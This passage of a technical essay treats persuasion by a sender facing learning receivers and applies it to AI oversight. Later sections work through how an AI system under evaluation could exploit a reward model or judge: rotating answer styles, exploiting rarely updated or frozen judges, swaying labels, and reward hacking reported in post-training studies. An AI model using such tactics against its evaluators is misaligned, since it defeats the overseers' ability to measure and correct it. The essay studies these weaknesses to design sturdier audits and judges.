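In the umbrella example, each extra 60% forecast on a day when the true chance is 20% adds 0.4 to the total miscalibration, which lowers the forecaster's payoff by $0.4\lambda$. If the receiver always rented at 60% and $\lambda$ were 1, the forecaster would gain 1 and lose 0.4, so it would exaggerate and she would stop believing it. In equilibrium, she rents after only a fraction $0.4\lambda$ of the 60% forecasts, so the forecaster has nothing to gain by exaggerating. The forecasts stay accurate, and the forecaster rents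 out umbrellas on a share $0.3\lambda$ of days. This share reaches the full 0.75 when $\lambda$ is 2.5.

The penalty rate at which the forecaster stops wanting to exaggerate equals the sender's gain from an extra unit of budget in Feng and Tang's model. But the two models differ when the penalty is weak. A receiver who believes every forecast lets the sender earn more than the persuasion value, while one who anticipates exaggeration keeps the sender's payoff below it. Guo and Shmaya prove that, for a broad class of error measures, the sender's best equilibrium payoff never falls as the penalty rate rises if the receiver has two actions and the sender always prefers the same one. With a high enough rate, the sender can get as close as it likes to the commitment payoff in almost all games.

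When the price is low, the sender may also choose more extreme forecasts. In one of Guo and Shmaya's examples, a product is worth −2, −1 or 1 to the customer. At a price of 1, the seller would earn 0.375 with the two forecasts that are best under commitment, but earns 0.5 with a pair that lie further apart. With that pair, the seller recommends the product less often (5/8 of the time instead of 3/4), but false recommendations cost it more, so the customer can trust its recommendations more.

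Guo and Shmaya also checked a real forecaster, the real estate site Redfin. It labeled some listings "hot homes", which it defined as having at least a 70% chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. Of the 2,150 such listings they followed in one Illinois county in 2018, 53.1% had an accepted offer within two weeks. With that many listings, chance can't explain the gap. The test doesn't show whether Redfin was exaggerating to promote the listings or had a poor algorithm.

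### Long-run reputation

A sender who meets many receivers, one after another, has a reason to protect its record even if nobody fines it. Best and Quigley ask in *Persuasion for the Long Run* (2017) when concern for this record can replace commitment. In their example, a third of a seller's goods are high quality, and customers buy if they think high quality is at least as likely as low. With commitment, he would sell 2/3 of the time, as the drug company would if both sides knew that a third of its drugs were good. Without commitment, he depends on public reviews, each correct with probability $p$.

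Customers who see the full history believe a recommendation only if the seller would lose at least as much from lying about a bad item as he gains from the sale. So whenever he sells a bad item, the expected loss of future sales cancels out his gain. He ends up with no more than he could earn from the good items alone, minus what false bad reviews cost him:

$$\frac{2p-1}{3p}.$$

This is 1/3 with perfect reviews and about 0.30 if one review in ten is wrong. Best and Quigley show that a patient seller can match the commitment payoff only if reviews are perfect and his best scheme never randomizes. The prosecutor's scheme randomizes, since he sends "g" for only some innocent defendants.

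The umbrella forecaster's scheme also randomizes, yet it earned the full persuasion value because its receiver uses the record differently. Jain and Perchet's receiver judges many forecasts together and believes the next one as long as the average is right, whereas Best and Quigley's customers consider what the seller would gain from lying now. They would expect him to lie if his record were good enough to survive another lie.

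Best and Quigley's solution is a review site that shows customers only a simple rating of the seller, good or bad. After he has had a good rating for a long period, the site checks whether his recommendations were accurate on average. If they weren't, it gives him a bad rating for a fixed time. Because customers don't know when the next check is due, they can't tell when he is most tempted to lie, so they respond to his average behavior. He almost always passes the check and earns nearly 2/3. The 2024 journal version, *Persuasion for the long run*, also concludes that full public feedback often makes costly punishment necessary and that coarse summary statistics can avoid this punishment.

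As evidence, Best and Quigley cite a 2002 rule that made American brokerages publish the overall distribution of their recommendations. The share of "buy" recommendations fell from 60% to 42%, and prices reacted more strongly to them. This fits the model, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. The published figures also showed how often brokers recommended buying, not how often they were right.

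### Sorting the record more finely

Given enough rounds, a calibration test catches exaggeration and changes in what a forecast means, but not blurring, because blurred forecasts are accurate on average. To detect blurring, the receiver has to compare the forecasts with something else she knows.

In the umbrella example, knowing yesterday's weather is enough to detect the blurred forecasts. Of the 75 days with a 60% forecast, 50 follow a rainy day, and it rains on 80% of them. The other 25 follow a dry day, and it rains on 20% of them. If the receiver tests the two groups separately, the blurred forecasts fail in both, and only the truthful forecasts pass. Feng and Tang suggest extending their model to tests of this kind, which computer scientists call *multicalibration*. Jain and Perchet leave open which tests make truthful forecasting the sender's best choice in general.

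A finer test needs more data, because each group must contain enough days to reveal an error. The receiver can also sort days only by information they have. Suppose the forecaster has a barometer that, after a dry day, shows an 80% chance of rain a quarter of the time and no chance otherwise. Truthful forecasts would lead to 25 rentals per 100 such days. But the forecaster can combine the 25 days with an 80% chance of rain with about 8 of the days with no chance, and announce an accurate 60% on all 33. A receiver who sorts only by yesterday's weather would find nothing wrong.

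## Do people and language models learn from signals in this way?

The guarantees for the sender assume that the receiver's regret becomes small. The exploits also assume that she bases her choices on her totals. Both assumptions could be false for real receivers. A single misread signal is weak evidence either way, because a learner is bound to make mistakes early. Better evidence would show how a receiver's responses change as she sees outcomes.

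### Receivers in the laboratory

In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) tested a version of the prosecutor's game on students. An urn holds two blue balls and one red one. One ball is drawn, and the receiver guesses its color. She earns $2 if she is right, and the sender earns $2 if she guesses red. In theory, the sender does best by saying "red" whenever the ball is red and half the time when it is blue, which wins two thirds of the time.

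The 2019 working-paper version reports six treatments with 384 students. The sender first chose a plan, which the receiver saw. The message followed this plan with a probability of 20%, 80% or 100%, depending on the treatment. Otherwise, the sender looked at the ball and chose a message freely, without the receiver seeing how. In three treatments the sender could lie, and in the other three the sender could only name the true color or stay silent. Each student played 25 paid rounds in the same role, with a randomly chosen partner each round and full feedback after it.

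The most detailed figures on receivers come from an extra treatment with 70 students, full commitment and only two messages, reported in the supplement to the published paper. The table gives the share of guesses that were red. The belief is the one that Bayes' rule gives for the message. A Bayesian receiver would always guess red in the first row and never in the second.

| Correct belief that the ball is red | After "red" | After "blue" |
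|---|---|---|
| At least 1/2 | 62% | 38% |
| Below 1/2 | 21% | 5% |

Receivers responded to the evidence, but too weakly. The word itself also influenced them, even though the plan on the screen showed what it meant. Some guessed blue even when the message proved that the ball was red.

Most of these mistakes were systematic. For each receiver, Fréchette and colleagues looked for a threshold where she guessed red whenever the correct belief was above it. Such a threshold fits every guess for 46% of receivers, and more than 80% of guesses for 89% of them. Only a quarter had thresholds within five percentage points of the one a Bayesian's choices would have produced. Some of the others were too skeptical and some too gullible.

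A sender who met the same skeptical receiver repeatedly could find her threshold and persuade her with little loss, as with Pan and colleagues' biased receiver. These senders met a random partner each round and couldn't know which threshold they faced, so it was better to leave a margin. Fréchette and colleagues estimate how informative the best plan would have been against the typical receiver in their main full-commitment treatment with unrestricted messages. Their estimate implies that the sender should have said "red" for about 37% of the blue balls instead of 50%, which raises the correct belief after "red" from 50% to about 57%.

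### What changed over 25 rounds

Experience made little difference to the receivers. According to the working paper, as the rounds went on they guessed red somewhat more often after strong evidence and somewhat less often after weak evidence, except in one treatment. These changes go in the right direction, but Fréchette and colleagues describe the effects of time as limited. Some senders also seem to have learned to give more information under full commitment.

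Under full commitment, though, the receiver doesn't have to learn what a message means, because she can work it out from the plan. She can still learn from feedback how to use a plan. The treatments with 20% commitment are closer to the learning model, because most messages come from a choice she can't see. In the treatment where senders could lie, they used this choice to say "red" for 89% of red balls and 64% of blue ones.

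Receivers had good reason to distrust the visible plan when commitment was only 20%, and they did. Under full commitment, they guessed red about 40 percentage points more often after a "red" message if the plan justified a belief in red of at least 1/2 than if it didn't. With 20% commitment, the difference was only 6 points. Receivers probably worked out much of the reason for distrust from the instructions, since their behavior changed little over the rounds, though experience with senders who lied could also have contributed.

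We can also use the supplement to estimate regret in the rounds where the visible plan named the true color at least 95% of the time. Under full commitment, receivers guessed correctly in 88% of these rounds. They would have been right in at least 95% if they had followed the message, so their regret was at least 0.07 per round. With 20% commitment, they were right 67% of the time, the same as if they had always guessed blue.

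A regret of 0.07 after so few rounds is consistent with no-regret learning. For a receiver who runs Randomized Weighted Majority on two signals, the regret bound after 25 rounds is 0.47 per round. She could guess blue every time and stay within that bound, even if the sender always told the truth. An experiment would have to be much longer to test the bound.

Fréchette and colleagues also describe earlier experiments on cheap talk, in which receivers trusted senders more than the theory predicts. In their own treatment with 20% commitment and the option to lie, all the receivers who didn't fit the Bayesian benchmark were gullible, meaning that they trusted messages that never deserved trust. Lin and Chen's sender exploits a different weakness, which is that a mean-based receiver trusts a signal for too long after its meaning changes.

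### Advertisers who bid for clicks

Online advertising provides much longer records. Advertisers bid repeatedly for places next to search results and can see how their bids turn out. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) studied such bids in Microsoft's auctions.

An advertiser's regret depends on what a click is worth to her, which the researchers can't observe. Suppose a low bid brings 10 clicks a day at $1 each, a high bid brings 20 clicks at $2 each, and she always bids low. If a click is worth $2 to her, she earns $10 a day and would have earned nothing by bidding high, so she has no regret. If a click is worth $4, she earns $30 and could have earned $40, so her regret is $10 a day.

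Nekipelov and colleagues therefore work out which combinations of value and regret fit the bids. In the example, an advertiser with no regret can't value a click at more than $3. The researchers infer the value by assuming that regret is small, so their estimates aren't evidence that advertisers have low regret. They describe this inference as a first step toward testing models of learning.

The data could still have contradicted the assumption, because some sequences of bids leave high regret at every possible value. In each advertiser's account, some listings (pairs of an ad and a search term) had tiny regret, but the rest, a large share, had regret spread out far from zero. Nekipelov and colleagues suggest that advertisers were still learning how to bid on those listings. That is plausible in a constantly changing market, but a bidder who isn't learning at all could also have high regret.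 To tell the two apart, one would have to see whether the regret falls over time.

Predicting new bids is a stricter test. *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning* (Noti and Syrgkanis, 2020) uses BingAds data to estimate what each advertiser wants and how she learns. Among methods that model bidders' incentives, those that assume no-regret learning predicted bids better than those that assume bidders always best respond to the competition.

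Noti and Syrgkanis improved their predictions further when they included a bias toward visibility in the advertisers' payoffs. If advertisers care about being seen as well as about profit, regret calculated from profit alone will be wrong. The bids may also reflect software as much as human judgment, because most of the large advertisers use algorithmic bidding tools, according to Nekipelov and colleagues.

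Neither study examines whether an auctioneer could exploit these bidders. Even a bidder with very low regret might be vulnerable to the scheme Braverman and colleagues describe, because regret measured against fixed bids doesn't count what she would have gained by bidding as she did when her value was different.

### Measured regret in language models

In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured the regret of language models directly. A model repeatedly chose among a few actions and, in the basic version, learned the loss for every action after each choice. The losses could change arbitrarily from round to round, change within limits, or depend on the choices of other models in a repeated game.

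In a large share of these tests, the models' regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, so their regret per round fell. But Park and colleagues also found simple cases in which this didn't happen with GPT-4. They say they aren't trying to settle whether any model is a no-regret learner, and experiments like these couldn't, because the definition requires low regret on every possible sequence of losses. GPT-4 is also an old model now, so its failures may not carry over to current ones.

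Their explanation for the low regret matters more for persuasion than the result. Assuming that a model's training data comes from human decision-makers who behave in a certain way, along with other assumptions, the trained model acts like *follow the perturbed leader*, a standard mean-based algorithm. If the explanation is right, a language model could do well on tests of regret and still be open to Lin and Chen's exploit. But the explanation is theoretical, and a model that produces low regret in some other way might respond to a change much sooner.

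Park and colleagues also propose a way to train models for low regret. Their method computes the regret of a model's choices and adjusts the model to reduce it, without showing it the correct action. In experiments, this helped in the cases where the models had failed. For a very simple network, they prove that minimizing this regret can lead to *follow the regularized leader*, a family of algorithms that includes Hedge. Hedge is mean-based too, so training for low ordinary regret may leave swap regret high. To fix this, a method would have to penalize swap regret instead.

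### Language models as receivers

Park and colleagues' models choose actions and see losses but receive no signals. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) have one model try to persuade another. The sender gets either one round or three to argue for a claim on a controversial topic, and the receiver states its position on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The test set has 475 cases from four collections of human arguments and debates.

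Stronger senders moved the receiver further. Three rounds with DeepSeek-R1 raised the support of the receiver, Llama-3.1-8B, by an average of 1.27 points, compared with 1.04 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.62 for GPT-4o and 0.42 for another copy of Llama-3.1-8B. The receivers also differed, as these averages with DeepSeek-R1 as the sender show.

| Receiver | Shift after one round | Shift after three rounds |
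|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.48 | 1.81 |

One round produced most of the shift in Mistral and Qwen, but less than a fifth of it in Llama. Llama shifted least after one round, but after three it had shifted more than Qwen.

These shifts are too large for a simple Bayesian receiver. Suppose the receiver always reports the point on the scale closest to its average belief. By Bayes plausibility, its beliefs can't rise on average, so only rounding can raise the reported position. Rounding changes the first and last reports by at most half a point each, so it can raise the position by at most one point. All three models exceeded that limit after three rounds. They may have been too easy to convince. However, the limit applies only if the receiver's initial beliefs were right on average, so another possibility is that the claims were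 better supported than the models first thought.

However one reads the shifts, they aren't learning from experience. The three rounds are three attempts to argue for the same claim, and Cheng and You describe no feedback that would tell the receiver whether earlier arguments had misled it. It therefore has no chance to discover that the sender's confidence is a poor guide to the truth. The growth over rounds may also come from the sender, since the larger models varied their messages more as the conversation went on. (Cheng and You also trained a small sender model to persuade, but kept the receiver fixed.)

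### Testing the exploit directly

None of these experiments tests whether a sender can build a signal's reputation and then exploit it. In Fréchette and colleagues' experiment, partners change every round and the receiver sees the plan. Park and colleagues vary the losses but include no sender, and Cheng and You's receivers see no outcomes.

A direct test could use Lin and Chen's game with three actions, L, M and R, and $\varepsilon=0.1$, shortened from 4,000 rounds to 40. The receiver hears signal 1 ten times in state A and then ten times in state B, and learns after each round the payoff every action would have given. After the switch to state B, a receiver who picks the action with the highest total payoff so far soon moves from L to R and stays there, as in the longer game. A receiver who notices the change moves to M within a few rounds, and the sender gains little.

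The same test would work on a language model that has the full record in its prompt. The model could add up the payoffs for each action, or it could rely on a recent pattern, such as the state being B in each of the last few rounds with signal 1. The link to the Follow the Perturbed Leader algorithm suggests that the model would add up payoffs, but only an experiment could show which method it uses.

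The experimenter would have to measure swap regret, because the exploit leaves the receiver with no ordinary regret on signal 1.

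## Which of these results apply to a judge trained on feedback?

An AI system often has information about its answer that the person or model judging the answer lacks. The persuasion model fits this situation quite closely.

| Persuasion | Oversight of an AI system |
|---|---|
| State | Whether the answer is correct |
| Sender | The system under evaluation |
| Signal | The answer, with any argument for it |
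| Receiver | A human judge, a judge model or a reward model |
| Action | A verdict or a score |
| Feedback | Later evidence about whether the verdict was right |

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate answers and developers train a *reward model* to predict the ratings. The developers then train the AI system to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. According to *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (2023), a system trained this way behaves as if it cared directly about what users do, such as merging the code it suggests, because training uses ratings and acceptance as proxies for those actions.

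*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) also treats the AI as the sender, but it assumes the human receiver knows the prior and the signaling scheme. A reward model starts without either and learns from labeled examples, so the results about learning receivers fit it better if their other assumptions hold.

Lin and Chen's sender plans over many rounds, while ordinary RLHF rewards each answer separately and so doesn't reward a system for building a reputation that helps it later. The system can still benefit from a reputation it didn't set out to build. If answers with many citations were usually right early on, the reward model will have learned to score that style highly, and further training will favor the style whether or not the answer is right.

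### Judges who are rarely updated

Lin and Chen's receiver can change her response after every case, but many judges trained on feedback can't, because human labels are expensive and often collected ahead of time, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out. Suppose the judge in the courtroom convicts on "g" and won't look at any outcomes for the next 1,000 cases. The prosecutor can send "g" every time and earn 1 per case instead of 0.6. The judge then convicts about 700 innocent defendants. If she had acquitted everyone, she would have made about 400 fewer mistakes.

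*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) argues that whichever side adapts more slowly in effect moves first. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers can tailor their emails to get past it. If the company retrains the filter every couple of hours, spammers who adapt once a week have to anticipate the next filter.

A reward model that stays fixed during training is like the slow filter. The slower side effectively moves first, which can be an advantage because it can choose its rule with the other side's response in mind. But a judge who goes only by the prosecutor's words has no good rule to choose. The prosecutor always sends whichever signal is most likely to get a conviction, so her verdicts no longer depend on guilt, and on average at most 70% of them are right. In the models that Zrnic and colleagues build on, manipulation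 takes effort. A judge who can't update needs evidence that is hard to fake, such as tests that a program has to pass.

If the judge updates after every $k$ cases, she can treat each block as a single round. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, analyze this method. There are $T/k$ blocks and each counts $k$ times as much, so a regret of $\sqrt T$ becomes

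$$k\sqrt{T/k}=\sqrt{kT}.$$

The table shows the effect for 100,000 cases, with all constants set to 1. The last two columns apply the earlier formulas for a judge who can only convict or acquit.

| Cases between updates | Regret per case | Prosecutor's guarantee | Prosecutor's ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.70 |

Slow updating can therefore hurt either side. If the judge keeps all her records, the prosecutor can't profit from every block. After 1,000 cases in which he sends "g" for everyone, he needs about 1,333 more to repair the signal's reputation. During those cases, he sends "g" only for guilty defendants, and she acquits them. Alternating in this way earns him about 0.43 per case, less than he would get by being consistent.

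A judge who retrains only on the latest block is much worse off. Suppose she convicts on a signal if at least 100 defendants had it in the previous block and most of them were guilty. In each block of 1,000 cases, the prosecutor sends a signal she distrusts for 100 guilty defendants and one she trusts for everyone else. At the next update she trusts the first signal and distrusts the second, so he swaps them. He wins 900 cases per block for as long as the game lasts, and only 200 of her 1,000 verdicts in each block are right.

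No method that updates on a fixed schedule can improve on the $\sqrt{kT}$ rate in general. An opponent can behave the same way throughout a block and change only between blocks, which makes each block equivalent to one round. *Multi-Agent Online Optimization with Delays* (2020) uses the same construction for delayed feedback. A result in *Minimax Regret of Switching-Constrained Online Convex Optimization* (2019) implies that choosing when to update doesn't help if the learner picks from a continuous range of responses. It can help a lot if there are finitely many actions. *Online learning over a finite action set with limited switching* (2018) shows that about $\sqrt T$ changes of action, or about 300 in 100,000 cases, are then enough to keep regret near $\sqrt T$. But the learner has to keep watching the outcomes, and a sender who can see the learner's current choice could make it the wrong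 one until the learner changes it.

Delayed feedback causes a similar problem. Joulani, György and Szepesvári show in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (2013) that delay multiplies regret when an opponent chooses the losses but only adds to it when the losses come from a fixed distribution. Delay is therefore a much smaller problem if the AI system's behavior stays the same.

### What the labels measure

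Every regret guarantee is about the payoff the judge learns from. If people label a verdict as right or wrong after reading the system's argument, the argument may have persuaded them too. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) simulates an extreme case, in which one model argues for an assigned answer that may be wrong. The paper describes this as a worst-case form of RLHF, where human feedback can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

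Even a moderate share of such mistakes can remove the judge's protection. Suppose reviewers label all guilty defendants correctly, but the prosecutor's case convinces them that some innocent defendants with the signal "g" are guilty. The judge convicts defendants with "g" as long as at least half of them are labeled guilty.

| Innocent "g" defendants labeled guilty | Convictions per 100 cases | Correct verdicts per 100 cases |
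|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 70 |
| 10% | 67.5 | 62.5 |
| 20% | 80 | 50 |
| 29% | 100 | 30 |

In every row, the judge has no regret and no swap regret according to the labels. Lin and Chen's cap still holds, but for a persuasion value calculated from the labels. Low regret here limits how much approval the judge loses, but it doesn't ensure that the judge is accurate.

Random labeling errors do much less harm. If reviewers mislabel 20% of defendants regardless of guilt or signal, a group that is half guilty will still have half its members labeled guilty, so the prosecutor's ceiling stays near 0.6. But the judge learns more slowly, and each point of regret measured by the labels corresponds to about 1.7 points of real regret. Whether the system can influence the labels therefore matters more than how many of them are wrong.

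Labels can also be missing. *Understanding the Role of Feedback in Online Learning with Switching Costs* (2023) shows that if a learner has $K$ actions and can observe only $B$ payoffs, her best possible regret per round is about $\sqrt{K/B}$, however many rounds there are. Ignoring constants, a judge with two verdicts has a regret of about 0.045 per case with 1,000 observations, and she needs 20,000 to reach 0.01.

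The sender must not be able to tell which cases will get a label. If the prosecutor knows which 10% of cases someone will check, he can send "g" only for guilty defendants in those cases, and send it for every defendant in the rest. The judge's record for "g" is then perfect, and the prosecutor wins 93% of his cases. Checking only the answers that the judge approves is also a problem, because a judge who rejects a certain kind of answer then never finds out that it has become reliable.

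### Verdicts and scores

When a judge can give only two verdicts, low ordinary regret limits the sender to about $U^*$, but many judges have more options. If a judge can refer cases to someone else, a sender can exploit that judge in the same way it can exploit the judge who could decline to rule.

The problem is worse with reward models because they give scores. Suppose 30% of answers are correct and the system's payoff is the score it receives. An informed judge scores each answer by the probability that it is correct. Bayes plausibility implies that these scores average 0.3 whatever the system does, so $U^*=0.3$.

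Now suppose the judge gives each style of answer its past success rate as a score. The system introduces a new style every 1,000 answers. It uses the new style for the 300 correct answers and the previous one for the 700 incorrect ones. The correct answers all score about 1. The incorrect ones start at 1 as well, because the previous style has a perfect record, and their scores fall only gradually to 0.3. After $j$ incorrect answers the score is $300/(300+j)$, so these 700 answers collect

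$$\sum_{j=0}^{699}\frac{300}{300+j}\approx 361$$

points. The system's total is about 661 points per 1,000 answers, or 0.66 per answer instead of 0.3.

If the judge's loss is the squared difference between the score and the truth, she has almost no regret, because her total loss on each style is about 210, the same as if she had given it a constant score of 0.3. But every answer she scored below 1 was wrong, so her swap regret is also about 210 per style. A judge who could only approve or reject answers, and who approved them when their style's success rate was at least half, would have approved 600 of the 1,000, which is no more than the persuasion value for a two-way verdict.

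### Too many signals to learn one by one

Lin and Chen's construction runs a separate learning algorithm for each signal, so regret per round scales as $\sqrt{|A||S|/T}$. With two verdicts, 1,000 kinds of answer and 100,000 cases, this is already 0.14. Regret is worse with free text because almost every answer is new, so a judge who treated each as a separate signal would learn almost nothing.

Holding the sender to $U^*$ doesn't require this much. Lin and Chen's proof sorts the rounds by signal and action, but it also works if we sort them by action alone, because both sides' payoffs depend only on the state and the action. For the cap, the judge therefore only needs low swap regret when all the signals are counted together, and the number of signals doesn't matter. (As before, this fails if the judge has private evidence, such as the results of tests that the system can't see.)

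A judge who always acquits meets this standard, though, and she makes no use of the evidence. To benefit from the answers, and to give an honest system credit for being honest, a judge has to generalize from one text to another. The usual approach is to compare the judge with a limited class $\mathcal C$ of rules that go by features of the text. Lu, Roth and Shi (2025), in *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses*, define *decision swap regret*, which in terms of payoffs is

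$$\max_{\{c_a\in\mathcal C\}}\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(v\big(\omega^t,c_{a^t}(x^t)\big)-v(\omega^t,a^t)\Big).$$

Here $x^t$ is the text and $c_a$ is the rule that replaces action $a$. For example, the judge's results on the answers she approved may be compared with how she would have done by rejecting those without a source. If the class contains the right response to an honest system's signals, Lin and Chen's guarantee for the sender also applies.

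The judge can keep this regret low by predicting how likely each answer is to be correct and then choosing the best verdict for that prediction. Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues (2023), in *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making*, show that the judge has low swap regret if the predictions are right on average among the cases that lead to each verdict, even if they aren't right for every stated probability. For the judge to compete with the rules in $\mathcal C$ too, Lu and colleagues require the predictions to be right on average for each combination of the judge's verdict and a rule's verdict, for example among answers that the judge approves and the rule would reject.

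*Multicalibration* asks for more. In the version used by Garg, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Oracle Efficient Online Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, a model $m$ that predicts an outcome $y$ is multicalibrated for a class of functions $\mathcal F$ if

$$\mathbb E\big[f(x)(y-v)\mid m(x)=v\big]=0$$

for every prediction $v$ and every $f$ in $\mathcal F$. A judge whose 70% predictions are accurate on average, but too high for long answers and too low for short ones, fails this test, just as the blurred weather forecasts failed once the receiver sorted them by yesterday's weather. For many natural classes, the condition is equivalent to a kind of swap regret: among answers with the same prediction, no function in the class would have predicted the outcome with a smaller squared error.

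Meeting this condition takes a lot of data. When $\mathcal F$ consists of linear functions, Garg and colleagues' efficient algorithm has an error of order $T^{-1/4}$, so the judge needs 16 times as many cases to halve it. *Improved Bounds for Swap Multicalibration and Swap Omniprediction* (2025) bounds a related quantity, total swap regret, by about $T^{3/5}$, or $T^{-2/5}$ per round. At that rate, halving the average would take about six times as many cases, though the paper suggests that a better analysis would lower the bound.

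Checking a rich class also takes computation. The standard method uses an *agnostic learner*, an algorithm that finds a good function in the class even if none fits perfectly. *Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties* (2025) also relies on one. In practice, an auditor could train a second model to predict the judge's errors from the text. But if that model can't predict them, the errors may still follow a pattern it can't learn.

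### Two competing senders

In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Lin and Chen's cap applies if we treat the two debaters as one sender, but it then shows only that neither debater can do better than it would by controlling both sides.

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, prove stronger results for several AI providers with different interests. They assume that some weighted combination of the providers' payoffs, with no negative weights, is close to the user's payoff, apart from a constant. In their example, a doctor consults models sponsored by different drug companies. Each model's payoff is higher for better treatments but also for its sponsor's drugs, and these biases cancel out when the payoffs are averaged. Under this assumption and some conditions on the available information, the user does about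 as well in equilibrium as with a perfectly aligned model. If the user instead evaluates all the providers and then consults only the best one, the result holds without the conditions on information.

Debaters who care only about winning don't meet the main assumption. Their payoffs depend only on the verdict, so any combination of those payoffs does too. If a judge gets 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, the judge's payoff also depends on the truth, so every such combination differs from it by at least 1/2 in some case.

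The user in these results also isn't a learner in the sense used here, because she either knows how each provider's model will respond or measures how useful each one is before choosing. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) also has providers commit first, and argues that users can explore a model and learn how helpful it is once the provider has deployed its weights. This fits a finished product better than a system that is still training against the judge.

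Some research on debate does use regret, but for the debaters. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), a proposer and a responder learn over many rounds, and exactly one of them loses each round. The responder's regret doesn't count losses in rounds where the proposer's claim was irrefutable. The number of mistakes the debate produces is then at most the sum of the debaters' regrets. This bound doesn't cover a judge whose own errors follow a pattern. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites work by Voudouris and colleagues showing that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and calls preventing the exploitation of judges an open challenge.

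None of these results covers a judge who learns from outcomes, but a short argument covers the courtroom example. Suppose a prosecutor and a defense lawyer both know whether the defendant is guilty, each tells the judge "guilty" or "innocent", and she later learns the truth. She uses a no-regret algorithm to choose which of them to believe, with regret of at most $\delta$ per case. If the prosecutor always tells the truth, believing him would have been right every time, so she makes at most $\delta$ mistakes per case and he wins at least $0.3-\delta$ of his cases. Similarly, the defense lawyer can win at least $0.7-\delta$ by telling the truth. One of them wins each case, so in any equilibrium the prosecutor wins between $0.3-\delta$ and $0.3+\delta$ of his cases, compared with 0.6 when he is the only sender.

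This limits how often each side wins but doesn't guarantee that either side wins the right cases. It also requires debaters who know the truth and are free to concede, whereas debate experiments often assign each debater an answer to defend. The judge still has to find out the truth afterwards from someone neither debater has persuaded.

### Auditing by verdict and by type of answer

The simplest check on a judge with two verdicts is to compare her accuracy with the accuracy of always giving the same verdict. If she does nearly as well, the sender can't be earning much more than $U^*$. In the courtroom, she meets this standard if about 70% of her verdicts are right.

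If the judge can give more verdicts, or gives scores, an auditor has to check each verdict or score separately and ask whether a different one would have been better for the same cases. For example, when the prosecutor kept changing his kind of evidence, every defendant the judge declined to rule on was innocent, so a random sample of 50 declined cases would expose the exploit. The auditor wouldn't need to know what kinds of evidence the prosecutor had used.

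Sorting answers by type as well as by verdict can reveal errors that cancel out when answers are sorted by verdict alone. Suppose a judge approves 1,000 answers, and 600 of them are correct. Approving them all looks better than rejecting them all. But if only 200 of the 500 answers with citations are correct, she would have given 100 more correct verdicts by rejecting those 500.

The number of labels an auditor needs depends mainly on the number of groups. Each group needs about 400 labels for an error of five percentage points to reach two standard errors. With one group for each of three verdicts, the audit takes 1,200 labels. Separating each verdict by 20 types of answer makes 60 groups and takes 24,000. About three of those 60 groups would fail the two-standard-error test by chance even if the judge had made no errors. A threshold strict enough to prevent most false alarms raises the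 total for 60 groups to about 67,000 labels.

These labels have to come from a random sample that the system can't predict and that includes rejected answers. They also have to come from people or tests that the system's arguments can't influence. These requirements limit how often an audit can happen. If people can label 5% of cases, even the 1,200 labels for the coarser audit take 24,000 cases to collect, and a judge who changes only in response to audits stays the same throughout.

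## What has happened when AI systems were trained against a judge?

One can test whether a judge has to keep learning by training the same system against a fixed judge and against one that learns. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) makes this comparison with a generator, which writes solutions to problems, and a verifier, which decides whether they are right. When the verifier was fixed, its share of wrong verdicts rose during training. When it learned alongside the generator, that share fell sharply, and the generator did better on all five benchmarks.

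A frozen receiver should make more mistakes as the sender adapts to her, so the result fits the theory. But the paper's explanation is that the generator keeps improving while the frozen verifier stays at the level of the original model, so more of the solutions are too hard for it to judge. This could happen even if the generator never learned to exploit the verifier's weaknesses. Exploitation should mostly lead the verifier to approve bad solutions, whereas a verifier facing solutions too hard for it may also reject good ones. The reported error rate combines both kinds of error, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

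### Fixed judges and invented policies

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied fixed judges in more detail. They used a large open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality. It graded answers to a wide range of requests on a scale from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller judges on about 164,000 of these grades. They then froze the judges, so the judges learned nothing more, and trained three small language models to earn high scores from them. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps with a batch size of 1,024, so a judge gave more than a million scores in the longest runs.

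By the end of training, most of the systems received nearly the highest possible score from the judge they had trained against. The grades gpt-oss-120b gave them depended on the kind of judge they had trained against. In the table, agreement is 100 when a judge and gpt-oss-120b always give the same grade and 0 when they agree only by chance.

| Judge used in training | Agreement before training the system | Grades from gpt-oss-120b during training |
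|---|---|---|
| 14B, scores immediately | 87.8 | rise, then fall |
| 14B, scores immediately, with a grading guide for each request | 89.7 | rise, then fall |
| 8B, reasons first, learned from grades alone | 86.0 | rise, then fall |
| 4B, reasons first, learned from gpt-oss-120b's own reasoning | 85.9 | keep rising |
| 8B, reasons first, learned from gpt-oss-120b's own reasoning | 89.3 | keep rising |

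A judge's agreement on ordinary answers was therefore a poor guide to how well it would withstand a system trained against it. The judge with the highest agreement failed, while the one with the lowest seemed to succeed.

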